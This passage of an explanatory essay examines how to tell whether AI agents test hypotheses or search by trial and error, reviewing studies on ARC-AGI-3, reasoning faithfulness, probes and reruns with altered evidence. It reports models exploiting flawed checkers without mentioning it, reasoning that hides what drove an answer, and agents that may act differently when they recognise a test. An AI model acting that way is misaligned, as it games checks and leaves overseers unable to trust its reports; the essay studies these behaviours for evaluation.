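When the task was to train a predictive model, giving the agent one or two steps from a successful run was enough to raise the success rate, and steps from a failed run did little harm. On the ion and molecule tasks, a few steps from a successful run rarely helped. The success rate rose sharply only when the agent received nearly all of a successful run. Receiving nearly all of a failed run cut the success rate to 12% or less.

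Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that even this much help does not repair the agents' reasoning. The harm done by replaying failed runs suggests that the existing transcript affects what an agent does next. But the replayed text contained actions and results as well as hypotheses, so we can't tell which mattered. In the ion task, a replayed failure may also have used up some of the limited sample.

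In the study, the models' reasoning ability accounts for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the choice of harness accounts for only 1.5%. That comparison covers two basic harnesses and three models that are now well behind the best. A harness can matter much more. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness.

### What 160 game replays revealed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026) examines how agents' ideas relate to their moves in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Staff wrote out a correct strategy for each public game, had AI coding tools compare these strategies with the reasoning in 160 replays, and checked the findings by hand. They found three common failures.

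The most common failure was that a model noticed what an action did but didn't work out what the action was for. In a game called cd82, the player turns a container and dips it in paint to copy a target picture. By its sixth step, Opus 4.7 had seen that one key turned the container and another applied the paint, but it never combined the two into a plan. Its observations were correct, but they didn't usefully guide its later moves.

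The models also mistook the games for ones they already knew, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combining keys, as Breakout. The models' stated hypotheses probably did guide them in these cases, since ARC Prize found that they wasted actions testing features the games didn't have. So an agent can test hypotheses and still play very badly.

In the third kind of failure, a model won a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that clicking teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough for this to work. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept a version of its mistaken idea and never recovered. Someone who saw only the first level might have concluded from the win that the stated hypothesis was correct.

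Opus 4.7 tended to fail by settling on a wrong theory and acting on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but didn't commit to it. In ar25, a game about mirror images, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect and then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Its reasoning came from a separate mode that encouraged it to describe its thinking, so it may have written or played differently in the scored runs.

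The best current models do not typically fail this way. ARC Prize's *Results* page for November 2026 lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The harness may also have caused some of the earlier failures. As of July, no leading model had passed the first level of cd82 with the official harness, but OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with a harness that kept its reasoning between moves.

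### When stated hypotheses predict choices

Other evidence suggests that models usually do what their hypotheses imply. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five models choose chemistry and biology experiments in small batches, after seeing the results of earlier batches. Each experiment combined several values, such as a solvent, a temperature and a ligand (a molecule that binds to the catalyst). Another model, GPT-5-mini, extracted the hypotheses from the models' reasoning and noted which values each hypothesis implied they should use or avoid.

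Of 26,920 hypotheses about values worth exploring, 94% mentioned at least one value that the model then selected for that batch. Some of these matches would occur by chance. One of the datasets has three temperatures and 12 ligands, and the models chose five experiments at a time. Five random choices would include any given temperature 87% of the time and any given ligand 35% of the time. For a hypothesis that mentioned three ligands, they would include at least one of the three 76% of the time.

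Comparing kinds of hypotheses gives more convincing evidence. The models selected about 80% to 90% of the values they had described as strong, about 70% to 85% of those they wanted to explore, and only about 12% to 21% of those they had advised against. Chance can't easily explain a gap that large, so the text helps predict what the model will do.

The link is still only a correlation. Suppose a model has already settled on ligand 7 and then writes that "ligand 7 is untested and worth exploring". The hypothesis would predict the choice perfectly without having influenced it. GPT-5-mini also had access to the final selections when it judged what the model believed, which may have strengthened the match. It didn't simply copy them, since in 35% of the batches a value it had rated as the model's favourite was missing from the selections. To show that the hypothesis affected the choice, a researcher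 would have to change the hypothesis, or the evidence behind it, and see whether the choice changed too.

The models were much worse at carrying out their broader intentions. They mentioned exploring in 92% of the reasoning texts, but how much they intended to explore had almost no relationship with how new or unusual their selected experiments were. They tended to stay close to experiments they had already seen, and instructing them to consider the whole range of options made no difference. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models sincerely try to explore but are bad at it. The evidence doesn't show that they are sincere, because a model that had only learned to write about exploring could produce the same results. Agents' choices matched their intentions better when the harness gave them a statistical tool, and better still when it also hid the list of past results so that they had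 to rely on the tool.

### Making the agent record its beliefs

Several of these problems come from having to reconstruct an agent's beliefs from ordinary text. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes a harness, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, that requires the agent to record its beliefs as it works. The agent registers each hypothesis with a prediction and a probability that the hypothesis is true. To change the probability, it must attach a piece of evidence that it has certified as sound. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only if the probability is at least 0.8, and as refuted only if it is at most 0.2. Any edit to an earlier entry leaves a trace.

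Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the protocol with GPT-5.5 on questions about why certain compounds prefer certain crystal structures in a computer model. For comparison, they gave the same model the same goal and scientific tools in a harness that made, carried out and revised plans. Over three runs, the comparison agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs. The agent using the protocol usually followed evidence with a belief update.

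The comparison agent may have revised its beliefs even though its count of updates was zero. It had no tool for recording a probability, so only an explicit update in its text could have counted. The agent with the protocol made an update whenever it attached evidence that changed the probability. The comparison therefore shows that the protocol makes updates visible, but not that it makes the agent reason better.

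The record lets an observer check whether the updates are reasonable. In one run, the agent lowered the probability of a hypothesis from 0.35 to 0.16 after a test. By Bayes' rule, this is correct only if the result was about 2.8 times as likely with the hypothesis false as with it true. An observer who knows some chemistry can judge whether that ratio is plausible. It may not be, because the agent chose the probabilities by judgment rather than calculating them.

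Evidence did change the agent's conclusions in some cases. One idea about the compounds' electronic structure fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and the agent replaced it with a refined version. When that version fell from 0.58 to 0.18, the agent looked elsewhere, as an observer would hope after a failed test.

However, every hypothesis that started with a confidence above 0.7 ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi note that the agent may have been confident only when it was right, or may not have tested those hypotheses hard enough. Hypotheses that combined earlier ones started at an average confidence of 0.81, already above the threshold for support, so a weak test could easily have left them there. The agent also certified its own evidence. The protocol makes it much easier to check the order of events and the response to a failure, but someone other than the agent still has to judge whether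 the tests were severe.

A weaker model may not use the protocol properly. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran computations, but never attached the results to any of the hypotheses.

### Does the written reasoning reflect what produced the answer?

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this in 2025 in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

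In another experiment, models trained on tasks whose checker rewarded certain wrong answers learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it in less than 2% of their reasoning traces. A coding agent might similarly copy a fix from a leftover test file and then write a sensible explanation about time zones without mentioning the file.

The rate of unfaithful reasoning depends heavily on the test. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, also from 2025, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models, without giving hints, whether one thing was larger than another, then asked again with the two things swapped. Models sometimes answered yes both times and gave a reason for each answer. These contradictions appeared in 13% of the question pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning turned on. The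 same Claude model did badly on the test with hints, so a model that avoids contradictions can still fail to mention something that influenced it.

The 2026 results are also mixed. The models in Akke and colleagues' experiments mostly selected the values they had argued for, while Okcu and colleagues' agents often failed to act on information they had. Even so, written reasoning can leave out an important influence and still describe a test that the agent ran and learned from, so the four checks on the transcript are still worth making.

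### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can sometimes detect an answer before the model writes it. They train a probe, a small program that predicts the final answer from that activity at each point in the model's reasoning. *Reasoning Theater*, a 2026 paper, used probes on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On easy questions that mostly required recall, the probe could predict the answer long before a reader could have guessed it from the text. On difficult science questions, the answer became predictable more gradually. Stopping the model once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the text on the easier set and 30% on the harder one, with similar accuracy. Much of the reasoning on easy questions therefore came after the model had, in effect, settled on an answer. But the model wrote that it was changing course mostly in responses where the probe's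 prediction also shifted substantially.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from an answer suggested by a user. The user had given it a calculation that was too hard for it. Its written working looked ordinary, but internal measurements showed that it had chosen an intermediate value to reach the user's answer.

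The same approach could help with the scheduling bug. Suppose a probe could predict the Tokyo agent's final patch before the agent booked its meeting. If the prediction stayed the same whatever day the meeting showed up on, the test probably had no effect on the patch, but if the prediction changed with the result, the test mattered. A probe's reading is only a correlation, since a model can contain information that doesn't affect its output, so researchers often also alter the internal activity and see whether the answer changes. Outside observers can do this with open-weight models, but the developers of the leading closed models don't give them the necessary access.

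## Rerun the agent under changed conditions

A transcript shows how an agent responded to the evidence it received, but not how it would have responded to different evidence. Another scheduling agent could produce the same transcript as the Tokyo agent, even though it would have written the same patch if the Tokyo meeting had shown up on the right day.

Nobody can tell these two agents apart for certain by reading the transcript. Zhang and Li (2026) prove in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* that, for any transcript and answer, there are two agents that would both produce them but would respond differently to a change in the evidence. A grader who sees only the original run has to give both agents the same score. The proof doesn't show that the two agents are equally likely, so a transcript can still favour one explanation. To find out, an observer can rerun the agent on a program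 in which the Tokyo meeting shows up on the right day, and see whether it still writes the Greenwich patch.

### Rats, students and withheld answers

Psychologists used changes like this to study learners that couldn't or didn't explain themselves. In the early 1930s Krechevsky gave rats a series of choices between doors that differed in position and lighting, and picked the correct door at random, so no rule could work. The rats still chose systematically. A rat might take nearly every right-hand door, then switch to left-hand doors, then to dark ones. *The Docile Nature of "Hypotheses"* (Krechevsky, 1933) uses the word "hypothesis" for any such systematic pattern that appears before an animal solves a problem.

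*Some Hypothesis Theory Models for Performance in Concept Learning Tasks* (Kenoyer, 1970) describes an objection from another psychologist, Spence, who argued that these patterns did not help the animals and would slow their learning. A rat that always turns right may just have a habit. To call the pattern a hypothesis in the sense used here, an observer would also need to see that failure makes the rat give it up.

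In the 1960s Levine found a way to see this in students. A student saw two objects side by side, chose one, and learned whether the choice was right. The objects differed in several ways, such as size, colour, letter and position, and one feature, such as "large", was always correct. After each of these trials, Levine gave the student four blank trials, in which the student chose as before but got no feedback. He arranged the objects so that each possible rule would produce a different series of choices. The table gives an example.

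| Blank trial | Left object | Right object | Choice if the rule is "large" | Choice if the rule is "black" | Choice if the rule is "X" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large black X | Small white T | Left | Left | Left |
| 2 | Large white T | Small black X | Left | Right | Right |
| 3 | Small black T | Large white X | Right | Left | Right |
| 4 | Small white X | Large black T | Right | Right | Left |

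There are eight possible rules (large, small, black, white, X, T, left and right) and 16 possible series of four choices, so someone choosing at random would match one of the rules half the time.

Halff (1971) reports in *The Differential Effects of Stimulus Presentation During Error- and Success-Feedback Intervals* that Levine's students did so about 91% of the time in a version with more features. The rule a student followed in the blank trials correctly predicted the next choice about 95% of the time. Students kept their rule after 94% of successes and dropped it after 99% of failures.

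Halff repeated the experiment with 40 students and got similar figures. However, Halff had told them that they could get a whole block of blank trials right only by using the correct solution throughout, and paid them eight cents for each perfect block. The instruction and the payment probably made their choices more consistent.

A learner that drops a failed rule may still be searching blindly. Some early theories assumed that after each error a student picked a new rule at random, with no memory of the rules that had failed. Trabasso and Bower (1966), in *Presolution Dimensional Shifts*, tested this by changing the correct rule without notice, for example from "large" to "red", after every second error. The change should not matter to a student with no memory, who is just as likely to pick "red" next as "large", but a student who has ruled out "red" will be slow to return to it. Kenoyer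 reports that students found the changing problem harder than one in which both features were correct throughout, so they must have remembered something from their failures.

### Blank trials for an agent

An observer can give an agent blank trials by asking it to predict several results and withholding the results until it has made every prediction. If the scheduling agent's hypothesis is the Greenwich conversion, it should predict that an 8 a.m. meeting in Tokyo will show up a day early, an 8 p.m. meeting in Tokyo on the right day, and a 5 p.m. meeting in Los Angeles a day late. If its hypothesis is that the program starts a new day at 6 p.m., it should predict that the 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. meetings will show up on the right day and the 8 p.m. meeting a day late.

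With six meetings and three possible answers for each, a random guesser would match a particular rule once in 729 tries. Trial and error doesn't help, because the agent never learns which predictions were right and so can't discard the wrong ones.

Asking the agent for predictions could prompt it to form a hypothesis. To keep the questions from affecting the original run, the harness can copy the run at that point, question the copy, and let the original continue. The copy should include any hidden reasoning that the model would normally keep.

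Schlag-Rey and Suppes, in *Higher Order Dimensions in Concept Identification*, point out that experiments with blank trials are limited by the small number of hypotheses they offer. A large program can fail for reasons nobody has listed. So if an agent's predictions fit none of the observer's rules, the agent might be guessing or using a rule the observer hasn't thought of.

### Seven changes to try

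The table shows seven ways to rerun an agent and the results to expect from trial-and-error search and from hypothesis testing. Real agents often mix the two methods, so most results will fall in between.

| What the observer does | Expected result for trial-and-error search | Expected result for hypothesis testing |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns single attempts from the same start | Most attempts fail | A reasonable share succeed |
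| Allows one submission and removes the checker | Success falls to the rate for a single guess | Success falls much less |
| Asks for predictions and withholds the results | Predictions fit no rule better than chance | Predictions fit one rule |
| Changes the rule midway | The agent starts trying candidates again | The agent notices a failed prediction and rechecks its earlier conclusions |
| Moves to a new instance with the same rule | The agent needs about as many attempts as before | The agent needs far fewer |
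| Alters or withdraws the evidence | The answer changes only if the checker rejects it | The agent changes its conclusion or says it can't tell |
| Asks for the cause before the fix | The stated cause is little better than a guess | The stated cause is usually right |

### How often does the agent succeed?

The simplest rerun keeps every condition the same. The observer gives the agent the same bug report, files and harness, allows one attempt, and repeats this many times. The success rate is the result that matters, because random sampling will make the transcripts differ.

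Suppose a company says its agent fixed a bug in a single attempt, but an observer reruns the agent 60 times and it fails every time. If each run has a probability p of succeeding, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − p)^60, which is 5% when p is 4.9%. The observer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 5%. More generally, if n reruns all fail, the upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3/n.

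The observer can also treat the company's run as one of 61 with the same chance of success. If exactly one succeeded, the chance that it would be the company's is 1 in 61, or 1.6%. This makes the claim of a single attempt doubtful. The company might have made many attempts and published the one that worked. Even at a success rate of 4.9%, it would need 14 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success, and 47 for a 90% chance.

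One success in the 60 reruns would raise the upper limit only to 7.7%. Thirty successes would put the rate between about 37% and 63% and make the company's claim easy to believe.

Sixty failures can also have innocent explanations:

- The provider may have updated the model without changing its name.
- The observer's harness may keep less of the model's reasoning, offer fewer tools or stop runs sooner. GPT-6 Astra scored much lower on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that discarded its hidden reasoning.
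- The model may have run at a different temperature or with less reasoning effort.
- Something outside the agent may have changed, such as a software package or a website it used.
- The company may have tried many problems once each. If it tried 4,000 problems and had a 2% chance on each, it would solve about 80 of them in one attempt, and an observer who reran any of the 80 would usually see a failure.

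An observer should try to rule these out before accusing anyone of hiding attempts. It helps to run the agent on a few problems it is known to solve. If it fails those too, the observer's setup is probably at fault.

A high success rate can also mislead. Once a company publishes a patch, later models may learn it in training, and 60 successes out of 60 would then show only that the model remembers the answer.

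### Take away the checker

Next, the observer can remove the test suite and allow the agent to submit only one patch, to stop it from learning whether a patch is correct. The agent should still be able to run the scheduling program and book meetings, because those actions provide evidence about the cause of the bug.

If each patch has a 1-in-40 chance of passing, the 40-patch agent succeeds 64% of the time with its test suite and 2.5% of the time without it. The Tokyo agent should do almost as well without the tests, though its success rate may fall a little because even a programmer who knows the cause of a bug uses tests to catch typing mistakes.

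A few runs are enough to detect a large difference. Suppose an agent succeeds in 9 of 10 runs with the test suite and 2 of 10 without it. If the test suite made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 0.5% of the time.

An agent that can run the program can also write its own tests and try 40 patches against them. The observer should therefore count how many versions of the program the agent runs before submitting one.

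### Change the rule midway

Alderete and colleagues changed the rule partway through the blicket task, in which a machine lights up when the player puts the right objects on it. At first, objects A and B both had to be on the machine. After it had lit up a certain number of times, usually three, A and B stopped working and C was enough on its own. The instructions did not mention that the rule could change. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, from 1948, similarly uses unannounced rule changes to measure how flexibly people think.

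The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, in a harness that guided it through four stages of investigation, and in the same harness with an added monitor. The monitor used a smaller model to read the agent's recent steps. If a rule seemed to have stopped working, the monitor alerted the agent and added a stage for investigating the change.

Some runs ended before the agent could detect that the rule had changed. The agent was always right if it answered before the change, and always wrong if it answered immediately after the third success, when the rule had just changed. The researchers therefore looked separately at runs in which the agent continued after the change. In these runs, the model alone was right 79 times out of 81.

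The next test made the new rule harder by requiring C, D and E together. The model alone was right in 22 of the 30 runs that continued after the change, compared with 31 of 33 in the four-stage harness and 41 of 43 with the monitor. All 33 answers that gave the old rule came from runs that had ended before any new evidence appeared, so the agents gave up the old rule once they saw it fail.

Hypothesis testing requires giving up a rule that no longer works, but a trial-and-error searcher would give it up too. The wrong answers are better evidence of the method. In all eight of its wrong answers after seeing new evidence, the model alone named all five objects. Putting all five on the machine lights it under the new rule, so the model may have stopped at a combination that worked without testing which objects the machine needed.

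The monitor's main effect was to stop agents from answering too soon. In the harder version, 14 of 50 runs in the four-stage harness ended just as the rule changed, compared with only 3 of 50 with the monitor. Alderete and colleagues call the monitor's alert a necessary condition for adapting to the new rule, because it came before every successful adaptation in the runs they examined. But the model alone usually adapted without any alert, so the alert can be necessary only for the agent with the monitor. The researchers also chose how to classify runs after seeing some of the results, and they tested models from only one company.

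An observer who changes the rule during a run should check that the agent saw the effects before judging its answer. With the scheduling program, the observer could replace the Greenwich fault with the 6 p.m. fault after the agent has confirmed its first idea, then require at least one more test meeting before the agent submits a patch.

### Use the same rule in a new place

An agent that has found a general rule should be able to reuse it. The observer could put the Greenwich conversion into the reminder code, let the agent keep its notes, and count how many patches it tries. The Tokyo agent should need only one or two.

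Kenoyer describes an experiment by Levine in which students solved 12 problems where colour was always the relevant feature, then 12 where the letter was. During the first 12, students increasingly began each new problem by choosing according to colour, but they stopped soon after the switch. They had carried a rule from one problem to the next, then dropped it when it failed.

The new instance must look different enough that the agent can't copy its old patch. An observer should also run an agent that has never seen the original bug. If this agent fixes the reminders just as quickly, the new instance is easy to fix, and the first agent's speed doesn't show that it reused what it had learned.

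### Alter or withdraw the evidence

Zhang and Li tested whether agents' answers depended on the data they analysed. They used 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark based on published studies of gene activity in individual cells. For each question, they made three new versions of the data. In the first, they shuffled and renamed items without affecting the answer. In the second, they removed the evidence, for example by deleting a gene. In the third, they reversed the evidence, for example by swapping two genes' readings so that a different option became correct. They checked every edit with a statistic chosen in advance.

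The agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, with three runs per question. They scored 95% with the original data and 83% with no data. When the researchers withdrew the evidence, the agents still earned 77% of the available credit on the benchmark. When the evidence supported a different answer, the agents chose that answer in 61% of runs and kept the original one in 30%. GPT-5.6 models gave similar results.

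One question asked which of four genes identifies a type of cell that lines blood vessels. The researchers deleted the correct gene, PECAM1, from the data. Opus 5.5 noticed that it was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left". The agent may have recognised the other three genes as markers for other kinds of cell. It got the right answer through prior knowledge and elimination, without trial and error or testing a hypothesis on the data.

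Zhang and Li propose a stricter score. An agent gets credit only if it answers correctly with the original data, changes its answer or reports a problem when the evidence is missing, and follows the evidence when it is reversed. The Claude agents scored 41% on this measure. Sonnet 5 had answered every original question correctly but scored only 31%, while Haiku 4.5, the least accurate of the three, scored 56%.

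The 77% figure is partly due to the questions requiring the agents to choose an option. In 35% of the runs with missing evidence, the agent said that the data could not settle the question, but in most of those runs it then gave the original answer anyway. When the researchers added an option for insufficient data, the credit fell by more than half, and accuracy on the original data did not drop.

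The agents could usually follow the evidence. On ten questions about genes, the researchers replaced the gene names with meaningless codes. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, but accuracy with data hardly changed. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. Prior knowledge therefore seems to explain much of the earlier failure. A scientist might also distrust data that contradict well-established biology, but most of the runs that kept the original answer did not mention any conflict.

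Edits to the evidence have to be thorough. During development, an agent discovered one of the swaps from an old file name stored inside a compressed file. The researchers then passed every version, including the original, through the same program to remove such clues. For the scheduling bug, it would be better to put a different fault into the program than to fake the result of the Tokyo meeting, because an agent could discover the fake by booking a second meeting.

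The observer must also grade the reruns against the altered evidence. When Zhang and Li had a language model judge the runs using the original answers, it usually scored agents that followed the reversed evidence below agents that ignored it.

### Ask for the cause as well as the fix

A fix can work without removing the cause. A patch that moves every evening meeting in New York back by a day would satisfy the users who complained, but it would leave the Greenwich conversion in place.

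In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They built simulated organisms with 20 invented genes, three outside signals and three visible traits, and gave each one a hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity, that pushed at least one trait outside its healthy range. An agent could run up to 31 experiments, raising, lowering or blocking genes or switching on signals. It had to name the fault before trying any treatment, so it couldn't find a treatment by trial and error and infer the cause from it.

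All seven language models did better at treatment than at diagnosis, so successful treatment was poor evidence that an agent had found the cause. On 20 organisms of medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 restored healthy traits every time but correctly diagnosed only 55% of the faults. Sonnet 4.6 also treated all 20 and correctly diagnosed 35% of the faults. A simple program that blocked each gene once and added up the effects scored 70% for treatment and 10% for diagnosis.

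The agents usually had useful evidence. For 53 of the 60 organisms studied, the available experiments could have identified the fault. In some cases, other faults could also explain the initial symptoms, but experiments could rule them out. In 91% of sessions on these cases, at least one result counted against a wrong explanation. The agents still gave the right diagnosis in only 30% of those sessions. In one example, an agent ran three experiments on a suspected gene, and each result pointed to the true fault instead. After 14 more experiments, the agent still blamed the suspected gene, but its treatment worked.

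The 91% figure doesn't mean that the agents chose their experiments well. About 19% of randomly chosen experiments would have produced such a result, compared with 24% of the agents' choices. At an average rate of 19%, ten random experiments would include at least one such result about 88% of the time. One such result may also not have been enough to identify the fault, because some organisms needed a separate experiment to rule out each alternative.

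Gogleva and colleagues gave all seven models the same 43 experimental records to see where the reasoning failed. Given two possible causes and what each predicted for every experiment, the models picked the right cause 88–100% of the time. This fell to 51–74% when they had to work out the predictions themselves. The agents therefore struggled largely with working out what each cause predicted, an essential step in hypothesis testing.

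Agents that both raised and lowered the activity of the true cause diagnosed it correctly 71% of the time, compared with 4% for agents that only raised or only lowered it. Doing both may have made the evidence clearer, or the agents may have done both because they already suspected the right cause. The study used artificial organisms and models older than today's leading ones, so the rates may not apply to real biology or newer agents.

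An observer can use the same procedure with a coding agent by asking it for the cause before it runs any patch against the tests. If the observer asks after a patch has passed, the 40-patch agent could work out the cause from the line that patch changed.

### How these tests can mislead

An agent with enough hidden attempts can pass several of these tests by trial and error. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success and the agent made 200 hidden attempts at each problem, it would usually solve the original bug, the reminder bug and a version with a different fault. An observer who saw only the final patches might conclude that the agent had adapted each time.

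Hidden attempts help much less when the agent can't find out which attempt succeeded. The observer should therefore keep the correct predictions and the final tests on a computer that neither the agent nor its operator can reach. The agent could still generate 200 explanations in its hidden reasoning and keep the ones that fit the evidence it has seen. If the ones it keeps then correctly predict six new results, the agent has used general claims and used evidence to eliminate the wrong ones, which is hypothesis testing by the definition used here.

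Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as people do. Kenoyer describes an experiment by Chumbley in which students received four training trials followed by seven test trials. Some gave no response during training, then answered every test trial correctly. Chumbley concluded that the instructions had led them to concentrate on the test. Anyone who watched only the training trials would have thought these students were learning nothing. An agent that spots signs of an experiment, such as an edited file or an unusual request for predictions, might also test its ideas more carefully than it does in ordinary work. Observers can reduce this risk by making the altered tasks look like the agent's usual ones.

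The largest obstacle is access, because outsiders can't rerun a model that a company hasn't released, and providers eventually withdraw older models. Some runs are also too expensive to repeat. For example, nobody is likely to repeat OpenAI's 10,000-agent run on the Navier–Stokes problem 60 times. An outside researcher could write altered versions of a problem and ask the company to run them, but would have to trust the company to report how many attempts it made.
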